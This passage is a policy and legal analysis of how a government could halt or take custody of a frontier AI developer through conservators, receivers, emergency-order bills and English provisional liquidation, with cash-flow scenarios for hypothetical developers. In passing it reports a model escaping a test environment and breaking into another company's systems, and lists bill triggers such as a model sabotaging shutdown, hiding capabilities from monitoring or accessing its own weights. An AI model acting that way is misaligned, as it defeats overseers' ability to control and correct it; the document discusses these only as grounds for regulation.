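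Almost any company can end up in bankruptcy or under a court-appointed receiver. But creditors can generally force a company into bankruptcy only if it isn't paying its debts, and a judge can appoint a receiver only after someone sues. In the Texas case, the SEC could sue because it accused the businessman of breaking securities law. Training a dangerous model doesn't by itself break any comparable federal law, so the government would have to find some other violation to sue over.

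The government can sometimes stop AI work without taking over the developer. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that in practice this forced Anthropic to end all public access to the model. Nobody had to take charge of Anthropic, because the company could cut off access itself. Congressman Ted Lieu's office called the export law an awkward tool for this purpose in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

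### The grounds for a takeover

Even for a firm that the housing statute covers, FHFA's Director needs a reason to act. Section 4617 of the U.S. Code lists twelve grounds on which the Director may choose to appoint a conservator or receiver:

| Kind of ground | What the statute lists |
|---|---|
| Financial | Debts greater than assets; likely inability to pay debts; losses that will use up nearly all its capital; too little capital and no adequate plan to raise more; critically low capital |
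| Conduct that harms the company's finances | Losing a large part of its assets or earnings through illegal or unsafe practices; violations or unsafe practices likely to make it insolvent or weaken it |
| Conduct alone | Willfully violating a final cease-and-desist order; hiding records or assets, or refusing an inspection; a conviction for money laundering or a related crime |
| Other | An unsafe or unsound condition to do business; consent by the board or the shareholders |

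If Congress added AI developers to the statute but left this list unchanged, most of the list still would not apply to Calder. The company can pay its debts and has no capital requirement to miss. The second group wouldn't help much either, because training a dangerous model might make the company richer.

In banking, an "unsafe or unsound condition" usually means a danger to the firm or to the people whose money it holds. A judge would probably hesitate to apply the term to a profitable company whose model could help someone build a biological weapon. To cover such a company, Congress would have to write a new definition.

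The cease-and-desist ground would be easier to adapt because it requires no financial trouble. It applies when a company willfully disobeys an agency's final order, which for an AI developer could be an order to stop a training run. Requiring a final order and willful disobedience protects a company that is still appealing or has honestly misread the order. But a developer might finish the run during its appeal unless the order took effect immediately.

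The concealment ground applies to a company that refuses to let an examiner see its "books, papers, records, or affairs". An AI version would presumably cover model weights, training logs and safety test results. It would also need an examiner with a legal right to see them, so Congress would have to set up some form of inspection first.

Consent may be the least contentious ground for a takeover. Section 4617 protects directors from lawsuits by shareholders and creditors if they consent in good faith. A board that feared its own model, but also feared how shareholders would react to stopping the work, might welcome that protection. This ground doesn't work against an unwilling company, though a board that expected to lose a fight might agree to the takeover.

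The money laundering ground requires a criminal conviction, which can take years, so an equivalent ground for AI crimes would come too late for most emergencies.

Congress would also have good reason to change the list's use of the same twelve grounds for conservators and receivers. The Director could respond to a refused inspection by appointing a receiver, who would then have to liquidate the company. Under an AI law, that receiver could end up selling the weights that the company had refused to show an inspector. A law meant to keep the weights in place would have to allow only a custodian with no duty to sell when the ground was misconduct.

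### A plan for AI companies that fail

In *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, the think tank New Consensus proposes a law for the collapse of the AI investment boom. The group expects such a crash to spread to the banks and lead to another round of bailouts. Instead of bailouts, it wants the government to turn failed banks and AI companies into public institutions, using money from the two industries.

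A council of agency heads would first designate the technology companies whose failure would do the most damage. A company might qualify if hospitals, banks or government agencies depended on its services and couldn't quickly replace them. If a designated company became insolvent, a new agency called FDIC-Tech would become its receiver, remove its managers and run it as a bridge entity. The agency would prioritize keeping services running over paying creditors.

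FDIC-Tech could also freeze the company's code, data and model weights to prevent anyone from deleting them or transferring them without permission, even if a contract or company policy required their destruction when the company became insolvent. New Consensus would also limit a penalty the Federal Trade Commission has used, which forces a company to delete models trained on improperly gathered data. FDIC-Tech could clean up such a model and keep it for public research.

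The plan's section on conversion also provides for a conservator. When a designated company is "failing or likely to fail", the government would place it in a federal conservatorship, which New Consensus compares to those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The conservator would keep the company operating for the public's benefit. The company would then become a nonprofit.

A failed frontier laboratory would turn into a public research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its board would represent scientists, civil society, government and the staff. The institute would concentrate on safety research, but it would also build "public option" models, and academic and nonprofit researchers could use the old company's weights under safety rules. (A failed data center company would rent out computing power as a public utility.)

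The "freeze" New Consensus proposes is narrower than a halt to AI work. It would protect the weights from deletion and unauthorized transfer while the company, and later the institute, kept working. An official who thought the weights themselves were dangerous might not want university researchers using them, even under strict rules.

New Consensus also doesn't explain when the receiver would replace the conservator, or why one company would need both. Perhaps the conservator would step in before insolvency and the receiver after it. The comparison with Fannie Mae is loose, because under this plan the government would take all the equity, convert the company as soon as it became insolvent, and never give it back.

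Under New Consensus's definitions, any payment to the old owners would be roughly the liquidation value of the company's physical assets, plus the value of patents and software with a record of earning revenue, minus its debts. Expected future profits are excluded. Suppose Calder had failed with equipment worth $50 million, proven software worth $250 million and debts of $200 million. The price would be $100 million, and the half-trained model would add nothing because it has never earned revenue.

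That formula might be defensible for an insolvent company. If Congress applied it to a solvent developer, shareholders would have a much stronger argument that the government had taken their property without fair payment.

Some of the plan's practical measures would suit a freeze. Designated companies would have to keep detailed technical documentation and deposit a copy of their code with a third party in escrow. A custodian unfamiliar with the company's systems would need both. The converted company could pay close to private-sector salaries and could not make mass layoffs. That would protect employees who wanted to stay, but researchers might still resign, especially if their shares had just become worthless.

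FDIC-Tech's funding plan might be harder to adapt for a custodian. Taxes on advanced chips and large training runs would fund it, along with premiums that are highest for the riskiest companies. New Consensus claims that the public would pay nothing. But the fund would start collecting only after Congress passes the law, so it could still be small when the crash comes, and several companies might fail at once. If a custodian used the same fund to freeze training at several developers, the tax on training runs would also bring in less just when the custodian needed the money.

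Other plans for an AI crash also depend on financial failure. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for turning failed AI companies into national laboratories under democratic control. Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters would let them go bankrupt. Their nonbinding resolution of October 2026 opposes any federal rescue, as Luckey (2026) reports in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*. New Consensus objects to ordinary bankruptcy because the highest bidder for the weights might be a foreign adversary.

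Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that wouldn't depend on a crash. According to the newsletter writer Morin (2026), it would take 50% of the stock of systemically important AI companies as a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. The fund might gain influence over who sits on the companies' boards, but even a very large shareholder doesn't run a company, and the bill's purpose is to share the profits.

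### Bills that would order a developer to stop

Two bills from July 2026 would give the government emergency powers over solvent developers. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

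The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut the systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its capabilities from monitoring, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

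After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (records of what the system did). The company then confirms that it has obeyed, and the department checks, inspecting the site if necessary. The penalty for disobeying is up to $20 million a day. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though that request doesn't suspend the order, and can go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

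The bill doesn't provide for a custodian. It requires the company itself to preserve the weights, which is close to one of a custodian's tasks, but it doesn't specify for how long or how securely. It also doesn't mention training. The Secretary could order any proportionate action, so an order might still cover a training run, but the actions the bill lists concern systems already in use. The Secretary can also use the emergency power only after an incident, which might be too late for a dangerous model that hasn't yet caused one.

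The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also before the U.S. House, comes closer to authorizing a freeze. Section 8 of this bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and it must arise in one of several specified ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

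Suppose Commerce serves Calder with a provisional order on March 1. Commerce needs only a preliminary determination to issue the order, and in an urgent case it can skip the usual warning. Calder has until March 11 to request a hearing. If it requests one that day, Commerce must hold the hearing and rule by April 10. The provisional order lapses on April 15 at the latest, unless Commerce replaces it with a final order based on written findings. A final order issued on April 15 lasts until July 14.

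Commerce can then renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. This is a stricter check than FHFA faces as conservator. Calder might argue at each renewal that a halted training run can't be an imminent danger. The bill partly addresses this by requiring Commerce to lift an order if the work would pose no such risk once resumed, which suggests the same test should apply to renewals.

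A purely precautionary freeze would be harder to justify. If officials knew only that the finished model might be dangerous, they would struggle to call the risk imminent halfway through training.

The order would also bind Calder's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped Calder break it. It would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. If a receiver later sold Calder's weights, the buyer would therefore be bound by the order until it lapsed. Violations could bring fines of $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison would probably worry executives at a rich company more than the fines.

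Section 8 gives no one custody of the weights, though, and doesn't require the company to preserve them. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, yet the emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. Commerce could allow some work to continue on condition that Calder improved its security. But section 8 wouldn't let officials take the stored weights away, even if they feared that thieves were about to copy them.

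Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to stop a model. The company had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Politico published the draft in October 2026. The company's representatives had been pitching it to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

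Under the bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model's release or use, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill's thresholds for deaths and damage resemble those in the FRONTIER Act.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim likes the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic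 has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc mentions a custodian.

Courts already appoint receivers, so a bill whose process began with a judge might have been a natural place to provide for a receiver instructed not to sell anything.

Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, now before the U.S. Senate, would create a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

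A government that receives the weights this way has only a copy, so the developer keeps its own and can continue training. Both copies need guarding, which may raise the risk of theft. The arrangement might still help with a later freeze, because officials would have a copy if the developer deleted its own.

The program would also have to develop options for overseeing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if it seemed likely to arise. Nationalization would go further than custody, because the government would own the company. The bill authorizes neither, so Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could take over a company. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a recommended plan for overseeing advanced AI within 360 days and update it every year.

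In September 2026, Semafor reported that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill, but they had not yet released its text.

### Who would look after the stopped work?

| Proposal | When it applies | Effect on training | The weights | Who runs the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Consensus | The company is failing | Continues for public purposes | Protected from deletion and sale, then open to approved researchers | A receiver or conservator, then a public board |
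| AI Kill Switch Act | After a serious incident | Not mentioned | The company must preserve them | Its own managers |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce can suspend it | No duty to preserve them in section 8 | Its own managers |
| S. 2938 | Before deployment | Continues | The government can demand a copy | Its own managers |

If Calder received an order under the FRONTIER Act, its chief executive could comply by stopping the training run that afternoon. The company would still be paying $30 million a month for chips. It might give up the lease or use the chips for another project, and either could be legal. The engineers could leave. If Calder eventually ran out of money, a bankruptcy court would decide what happened to the weights. The order would bind any buyer for as long as Commerce kept renewing it.

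There are good reasons to leave the managers in charge anyway. They understand the systems, and they want to protect weights that may be worth billions. The government does not have to find people who can run an AI company, and shareholders keep their votes and may have fewer grounds to sue. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable suggests that a developer can carry out an order to stop without a custodian, at least when the order concerns a model's release.

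Managers who have just lost control of a model may be the wrong people to guard it. The Kill Switch Act's covered incidents include a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, and the bill would then leave the same company to preserve those weights, using the security that had just failed. Government inspectors could check the company's work, but they couldn't replace the people doing it. A company that intended to resume training as soon as possible would also have little reason to take the chips apart or let its research team go elsewhere, even if the freeze was likely to last for years.

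Banking law suggests a way to use both approaches, in which a regulator first orders a bank to stop and takes it over only if the bank willfully violates the order. Congress could write the same sequence into an AI law. A cooperative developer would keep its own managers, but a custodian could take over if the developer defied the order, hid copies of the weights or asked for help.

The two House bills already contain the first part of this sequence and might leave room for the second. The FRONTIER Act directs a court to issue an injunction "or other order requiring compliance" against a company that breaks an emergency order, and the Kill Switch Act lets the Attorney General ask a court for "appropriate relief". A government lawyer could argue that either phrase allows a judge to appoint a receiver when fines have failed. But neither bill mentions receivers, so a judge might well refuse.

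Congress could add a custodian to the FRONTIER Act before passing it. Adding one later would require careful drafting, because section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A later law could give a custodian that power only by expressly referring to section 8.

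## Would either mandate hold AI work still?

A conservator could probably freeze a developer's work for a few months. After that, the main problem is money, because the developer would still have to pay its suppliers. Under a statute like FHFA's, running out of money would turn the conservatorship into a receivership.

A hypothetical developer, Harwick, much larger than Calder, shows how quickly this could happen. Harwick has $20 billion in cash and no bank debt. Every month it pays $2 billion for computing, under contracts it can't leave early, and $0.3 billion for everything else, mainly salaries. Customers pay it $1.5 billion a month to use its finished models. Investors have been covering the $0.8 billion monthly gap, but they would presumably stop once the government took over.

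### How long the cash would last

If a custodian stops all of Harwick's work, including its service to customers, the company loses $2.3 billion a month and runs out of cash in a little under nine months. If the stop begins on January 1, the cash is gone by late September. The 60-day rule on unpaid debts in section 4617 of the U.S. Code could then put Harwick in receivership by the end of November.

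If the custodian stops only the training, customers keep paying and the company loses $0.8 billion a month, so its cash would last 25 months. That assumes customers will stay even though its models have stopped improving. If revenue instead fell by 5% every month, the cash would last about 16 months.

A full stop lasting three years would cost nearly $83 billion, including $72 billion for idle computers. Harwick's own cash would cover less than a quarter of that. A custodian's budget wouldn't help much. FHFA funds itself by charging the companies it regulates, and the Supreme Court noted that it collected a little over $311 million in the 2020 fiscal year. That amount would pay Harwick's costs for four days.

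The custodian could rent the chips to other companies. If they paid 70% of what Harwick pays, the monthly loss during a full stop would fall to $0.9 billion and the cash would last 22 months. But the most likely customers for that many AI chips at short notice are other AI developers, so the custodian would be funding Harwick's freeze by helping its competitors train their models.

### Canceling the computing contracts

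A custodian can also repudiate the computing contracts. That would cut Harwick's spending to $0.3 billion a month, so its cash could last five and a half years. But the cloud companies that own the chips could claim damages.

Suppose the contracts have four years left, so Harwick has promised to pay another $96 billion, and the cloud companies can rent the same chips to others for 20% less. The cloud companies would claim the difference, $19.2 billion. The custodian could reply that this is lost profit, which the housing statute excludes from damages. If the custodian lost that argument, Harwick would have $0.8 billion left after paying, enough for less than three months. If a court decided that the contracts were leases, the cloud companies could claim only the rent up to the cancellation, and Harwick would keep nearly all its cash.

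It may be better to cancel only the computing that Harwick used for research. Suppose serving customers takes a fifth of its chips. The custodian keeps that fifth, at $0.4 billion a month, and cancels the rest. The damages, worked out the same way, come to about $15.4 billion, which Harwick can pay. Harwick then takes in $1.5 billion a month and spends $0.7 billion, so it makes money, at least at first. If revenue falls 5% a month, Harwick starts losing money after about 15 months and runs out of cash after almost four years.

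| What the custodian does | Monthly result at the start | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stops everything, keeps the contracts | Loses $2.3 billion | About 9 months |
| Stops everything, rents out the chips at 70% of cost | Loses $0.9 billion | 22 months |
| Stops everything, cancels all computing, pays $19.2 billion in damages | Loses $0.3 billion | Under 3 months |
| Stops everything, cancels all computing, owes no damages | Loses $0.3 billion | 5½ years |
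| Stops training only, revenue steady | Loses $0.8 billion | 25 months |
| Stops training only, revenue falls 5% a month | Loses $0.8 billion | 16 months |
| Stops training, cancels research computing, pays $15.4 billion in damages, revenue falls 5% a month | Gains $0.8 billion | Almost 4 years |

The last row depends heavily on what the cloud companies can charge the next customer. If they could get only half the old price, damages for the research computing would be $38.4 billion, and Harwick couldn't pay. Prices would be most likely to fall that far if the government froze several developers at once, because all their chips would come onto the market together. New Consensus expects a similar collapse in chip prices if AI companies fail and sell their hardware. Canceling contracts is therefore a more promising way to freeze one developer than the whole industry.

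A large claim could also push Harwick into receivership before anyone pays it. The statute's test for unpaid debts excludes those in genuine dispute, so Harwick could probably pass it until the lawsuit ended if the conservator contested the damages in good faith. The test that compares assets with obligations has no such exception. Harwick's assets include its model weights, and it isn't clear what they are worth if nobody may use or sell them. Harwick might be comfortably solvent if the weights were valued at what a competitor would pay, but could fail the test within months of canceling the contracts if they were valued at zero.

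These claims are less of a problem for a receiver. The cloud companies would rank with the other general creditors, behind the receiver's own expenses, which include the cost of preserving the assets. The company is closing anyway, so it doesn't have to survive its debts as it would under a conservator.

### How Harwick compares with real developers

Harwick's computing bill is close to Anthropic's. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from Anthropic's stock market prospectus that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost another $2.4 billion. The total is about $2 billion a month, four-fifths of it for research.

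Anthropic is much stronger in other ways. Its revenue over the same six months was $16.28 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash at $131 billion. At its recent rate of spending, Anthropic could stop work completely and still pay for computing for more than five years.

But its bills are about to grow. According to Kahn, Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it owes much of that whether or not it uses the computers. If the whole sum fell due evenly over five years, which is only an assumption, Anthropic would owe about $7.9 billion a month. Its cash would then last less than a year and a half in a complete halt.

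Anthropic's revenue is also less secure than its bills. About 80% comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver, roughly four months' revenue at its rate in the first half of the year. It has been trying to move business customers to multi-year deals they can't cancel, which would make a partial freeze easier to finance.

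OpenAI might run into trouble sooner. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but was still far from profitable, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). A July investor presentation put its future computing bill at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). A freeze would almost immediately hurt a company that depends on investors to cover its losses, because few people would invest in a business that the government had just stopped.

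A custodian might also have little hardware to take control of. According to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI had no debt in June and was spending only $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment. Anthropic's cloud suppliers own the data centers and chips that its models run on. A custodian of either lab would mostly take over contracts with the companies that control the hardware.

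So a freeze would need those suppliers' cooperation. After a conservator's first 45 days, a cloud company that hadn't been paid could end the contract and switch off the machines. Cloud companies could also help enforce the freeze, since they could probably tell a custodian if someone had quietly restarted a large training run. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that they may come to act almost as regulators, and cites reports that Amazon's cloud business warned officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model.

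### What keeps its value when the work stops

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* gives the most detailed account of what a government would get by seizing an AI laboratory. The blogger jhallard wrote it as a thought experiment, informed by a few years on the technical side of such a laboratory. It includes no measurements of how fast anything loses value, so its timings are rough guesses.

On this account, a seized model would fall behind the best closed models within three months, and within a year it might be worse than what capable hobbyists could run on their own computers. Weights lose commercial value because competitors improve, even though the file stays the same. A custodian therefore has to hurry if it means to sell them, but can take as long as the money lasts if it only has to keep them safe. Storage is also cheap, since a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each,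 fits on a single ordinary disk.

A model's price can fall without the model becoming less dangerous. If it can help someone make a biological weapon today, it will still be able to next year. It adds less risk once anyone can download an equally capable model, but a custodian couldn't assume that such a model was available just because customers had stopped using this one.

A custodian would find it harder to keep researchers than files. Researchers can easily leave for a competitor because California doesn't allow contracts that would stop them. Many of the most important ones are already rich, so extra pay may not hold them. jhallard expects three or four key people to leave over a month, rather than a mass walkout, and everyone else to then lose time to reorganizing. Much of what these key people know isn't written down, so a custodian can't take custody of it.

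In that scenario, the government wants to use the laboratory and needs it to stay ahead. A freeze would require only enough people to look after the systems and restart them later. Slower work causes the damage in jhallard's story, but it would not matter to a custodian who had stopped the work on purpose. However, researchers might leave faster in a full stop, because they would have no research to do, unlike those in the story.

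Developers are also trying to automate their own research, which jhallard thinks could make staff matter less. More of a company's ability would then be in its models. A custodian could lose more people and still restart the work, but a thief or buyer who got the weights would have more of what they needed to continue it.

| Part of the company | While the work is stopped | If the company breaks up |
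|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file doesn't change, but its price falls as competitors improve | A buyer can run them immediately |
| Rented chips | Cost the same whether or not anyone uses them | Another developer could be using them within weeks |
| Researchers | Leave gradually, perhaps faster in a full stop | Many join competitors |
| Code, data and logs | Stay intact, but become harder to use as their authors leave | Useful to a buyer with its own researchers |
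| Customers | Stay for a while if the service continues | Move to other models |

### The arguments over a conservator

A conservator can give the company back, and until then the weights stay with the people who understand them. If officials decide after four months that Harwick's half-trained model is safe, the engineers can resume the run. Employees also have a reason to stay, because their shares keep some value.

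Since *Collins*, a conservator whose statute has the right clause may also put the public's interest ahead of the company's, and courts can do little to restrain it. The conservator could therefore stop some work and let the rest continue, for example by halting large training runs but allowing safety research.

The main argument against a conservator is its duty to make the company sound. As long as Harwick keeps its computing contracts, it needs 53% more revenue to break even, and it would have to earn this from aging models. The conservator could raise prices or cut staff, but the obvious solution would be a better model. Anthropic writes in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core plan as having AI improve AI, and reports the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A conservator who used the prospectus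 as a guide to soundness would order the work that officials wanted to stop.

The figures for Harwick temporarily weaken this argument. If the conservator cancels the research computing and the damages are modest, Harwick makes money for about 15 months. During that time, the conservator could truthfully say that giving up research had made the company sounder. As customers left, the case for a new model would return.

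Serving customers also makes it harder to say which work has stopped. Users' requests and reactions are valuable training data, so a company that kept serving them would keep collecting material for its next model. The finished model would also need repairs. If it began giving dangerous medical advice, engineers would want to retrain it, and the conservator would have to decide whether that was maintenance or new development. A conservator who understood the technology could probably draw a sensible line, but would need help from employees who mostly wanted to resume training.

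A conservator's discretion also weakens a freeze meant to last, because a successor could use the same discretion to restart the work.

### The arguments over a receiver

Because a receiver has no company to save, Harwick doesn't have to earn revenue or keep up with competitors, so nobody can argue that it needs a new model to survive.

Closing the company would also break up its research team, which might do more lasting damage to the program than taking away its chips. jhallard points out that Meta hired leading researchers from competitors for tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught back up with the top American laboratories. If a strong team is that hard to assemble, a buyer who got Harwick's weights and code might struggle to develop the next model. Meta is only one example, though, and competitors that already have good teams would have less trouble.

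A receiver might be able to keep the weights locked up longer than a conservator could, by moving them and Harwick's cash to a bridge entity and leaving the computing contracts with the old company. Guards, storage and salaries would cost $0.3 billion a month, or $18 billion over the full five years that the housing statute allows, and Harwick has enough money to cover that.

Creditors would have good reason to object if a receiver spent their money keeping a model locked away. A receiver is supposed to get the best value for the assets, and a model that nobody may use for five years will sell for very little at the end. If Congress wanted a receiver to hold a model this way, it would have to explicitly allow it and probably pay the creditors.

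If the agency sold the entity at the end of the five years, nobody could undo the sale of the weights. A buyer that promised to keep them secure might still lose them to a thief, and paying damages wouldn't recover the copies. New Consensus proposes that the government committee that screens foreign investment automatically review such sales. That might keep the weights away from a foreign rival, but an American competitor would pass the review and could continue the training immediately.

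New Consensus also warns that a failed AI company's records of users' conversations, some of them about health or money, could end up with advertisers and data brokers. A freeze would preserve those records along with the weights, and a receiver could sell the records unless instructed not to.

After a receivership, little could be restarted, because someone else, probably another AI developer, would have the researchers and chips. The Cairo Review describes the leading laboratories as closely tied to cloud contracts, chip purchases and the market for researchers. When one of them closes, the others can hire its people and rent its computers. A conservatorship has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a frozen developer also loses people to its competitors. Freezing one company may therefore slow AI development overall much less than it slows that company.

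### A pause of a few months

For a short pause, the conservator is clearly the better choice. A three-month full stop would cost Harwick $6.9 billion and leave it with $13.1 billion, so the conservator wouldn't need to cancel contracts or ask for public money. The 45-day bar on suppliers canceling their contracts would end halfway through, but they would have little reason to leave while they were being paid.

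The legal case for a temporary pause is also stronger, because a conservator could present one for safety tests or security repairs as a step toward a sound business. An end date would help retain staff, since most people can wait three months for interesting work to resume.

Harwick would still lose ground. If jhallard is right about how quickly models fall behind, it could lose its place among the leaders during a three-month pause, and customers who left during a full stop might not come back. Keeping the service running would reduce the damage and lower the cost of the pause to $2.4 billion.

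A receiver would be too drastic for a pause this short, because nobody could give the company back afterward. Unless officials distrusted Harwick's managers, ordering them to pause the work might be enough.

### A halt with no end date

Neither office suits a complete halt to AI work that might last for years. A conservator who kept the contracts would run out of money in about nine months, and the law would then call for a receiver. Canceling the contracts might leave Harwick owing more than it had. A receiver could keep the work stopped for up to five years, but only by neglecting the creditors, and would eventually have to sell the weights or close the bridge entity.

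A partial halt is more realistic. If a conservator stopped training, canceled the research computing and continued to serve customers, Harwick might keep operating for almost four years. That would require a good market for the unwanted chips, customers who leave slowly, and a court that accepts a permanent end to research as part of carrying on the business. Any of these conditions could fail. The second seems the most likely to fail, because customers could switch to a competitor's newer model at any time.

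If the Treasury paid Harwick's bills, as it did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the company could stay solvent indefinitely, but the conservator would still have a legal duty to restore a business that officials had no plan to reopen. Congress would have to change that duty and explain why taxpayers were spending $2 billion a month on idle chips. Congress would probably prefer to settle with the cloud companies.

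### Closing the program for good

If the government wanted to end Harwick's work permanently, a receiver would be the natural choice, because receivers close companies and pay their creditors. The receiver could keep the finished model running for a few months while hospitals and other customers moved to something else, then shut it down. A conservator would be trying to do the same thing with powers Congress intended for rescuing companies.

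But the receiver would need instructions that no existing statute contains. Under the ordinary rules, it would sell the weights. A law for a permanent wind-down would have to forbid that sale and either require someone to store the weights or order their deletion. The housing statute lets a custodian destroy a company's records if it considers them unnecessary, but not until six years after the conservatorship or receivership ends. It has no similar provision for valuable assets.

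Deletion could cost shareholders more than creditors. If the cloud companies won $19.2 billion in damages, Harwick's $20 billion in cash might cover that and the costs of closing, so creditors could be repaid almost in full. Shareholders would get almost nothing, and they would argue that the government had destroyed the one asset that made their shares valuable. The Cairo Review expects any direct takeover to raise problems that include compensation and constitutional objections. These would be most serious if the company had been able to pay its debts.

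Deleting every copy of the weights could also be difficult, because copies may be on backup systems, on cloud servers in several countries, or with business partners. Appointing a conservator first could help, since the conservator could find and secure them all before a receiver took over and creditors began filing claims.

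## Is there a legal office whose only task is to preserve?

Under English law, a provisional liquidator keeps a company as it is for a short time. Some American states have a similar office for insurance companies. In both cases, the officeholder holds the company only until a court or regulator decides whether to release, repair or close it. Between them, these laws already contain most of the terms that a freeze on AI work would need. The main exception is a purpose clause that puts the halt ahead of the company's solvency.

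### Holding a company until a judge decides

An English court may take months to hear a request to wind up a company, and the managers could empty the bank accounts in the meantime. Section 135 of the Insolvency Act 1986, *Appointment and powers of provisional liquidator* (2013), therefore lets the court appoint a provisional liquidator at any time after it receives the request. Courts in Australia, Canada and Hong Kong have similar powers. The provisional liquidator takes over from the directors but doesn't normally judge creditors' claims or pay them. A textbook chapter, *Appointment of a Provisional Liquidator*, describes the purpose as "one entirely of preservation".

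The company doesn't have to be insolvent. A court can also wind up a company if it thinks that would be "just and equitable", and a government minister can ask for this in the public interest. According to the Insolvency Service's *Provisional Liquidators* (2011), a special unit of official receivers handles the cases that ministers bring. If a company has several sites, the Service's *Action Following Appointment of Official Receiver as Provisional Liquidator* tells staff to enter them all at once, before anyone can warn the directors. A custodian would want to do the same at an AI developer's offices, though the weights might be on a cloud company's machines.

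The High Court of Justice's *London Bridging Limited (In Administration), Re* (2026) shows how quickly a court can act. The applicants believed that a small company called Twinwin had received mortgage money that should have gone to them. They applied on a Thursday in March, without telling Twinwin, and the judge appointed provisional liquidators the next day. She first had to decide that a court would probably wind up Twinwin at the full hearing, and that no milder measure could secure the assets in time. Her order set a date for Twinwin to answer. One of the applicants promised to pay damages if the appointment turned out to be wrong.

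A provisional liquidator has only the powers the court grants, but even a narrow order can leave room for a sale. In December 2025, a court appointed two provisional liquidators over Versilia, which ran onboard sales for airlines. They could carry on the business as far as necessary to preserve its assets, and could pay the staff while the money lasted. Their own pay came from the company's property. They could not part with the assets until the court allowed it, except in carrying out their functions, which included protecting those assets.

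Nine days later, the provisional liquidators sold most of Versilia's business for £70,000. The company had lost its main contracts, and valuers had advised that delay would probably reduce the price. In the High Court of Justice's *Aerovías Del Continente Americano SA Avianca & Ors v Versilia Solutions Limited* (2026), the judge ruled that turning these assets into cash had protected them, because their value was falling. He stressed that the facts were unusual and that provisional liquidators should ask the court before selling a business. He also discussed an earlier case in which a judge had stopped provisional liquidators from selling legal claims that the companies needed for their own defense, even though the order in that case included a power to sell.

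A custodian of an AI developer could make the same argument as Versilia's provisional liquidators, since the price of model weights also falls with time. A freeze has to preserve the weights themselves even as their price falls, and the law would need to make that explicit.

Provisional liquidation is also a poor fit for a temporary freeze, because somebody would have to ask the court to close Calder, the invented AI developer, and show that it probably would, before the court could appoint anyone over the company. The judge in the Versilia case called the power "draconian" because using it often ends a business immediately.

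### English administration puts rescue first

Administration is the usual English procedure for a company that might survive. A court, the company, its directors or certain lenders can appoint the administrator. The administrator's first legal aim is to rescue the company as a going concern. If that isn't practicable, the second is to get creditors more than they would receive from an immediate winding up. The last is to sell property to pay secured or preferential creditors.

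Creditors can't sue the company during administration unless the administrator or the court agrees. But the administrator can sell the business, sometimes on the first day under a deal made in advance. Versilia's directors had asked for this kind of administration, with a sale to a connected party, but later agreed to drop the request.

An administrator told to freeze Calder would face the same conflict as an American conservator between rescuing the company and halting its work. Congress could still usefully rank the aims, with the halt first and the company's rescue further down.

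### Conservation orders for insurers

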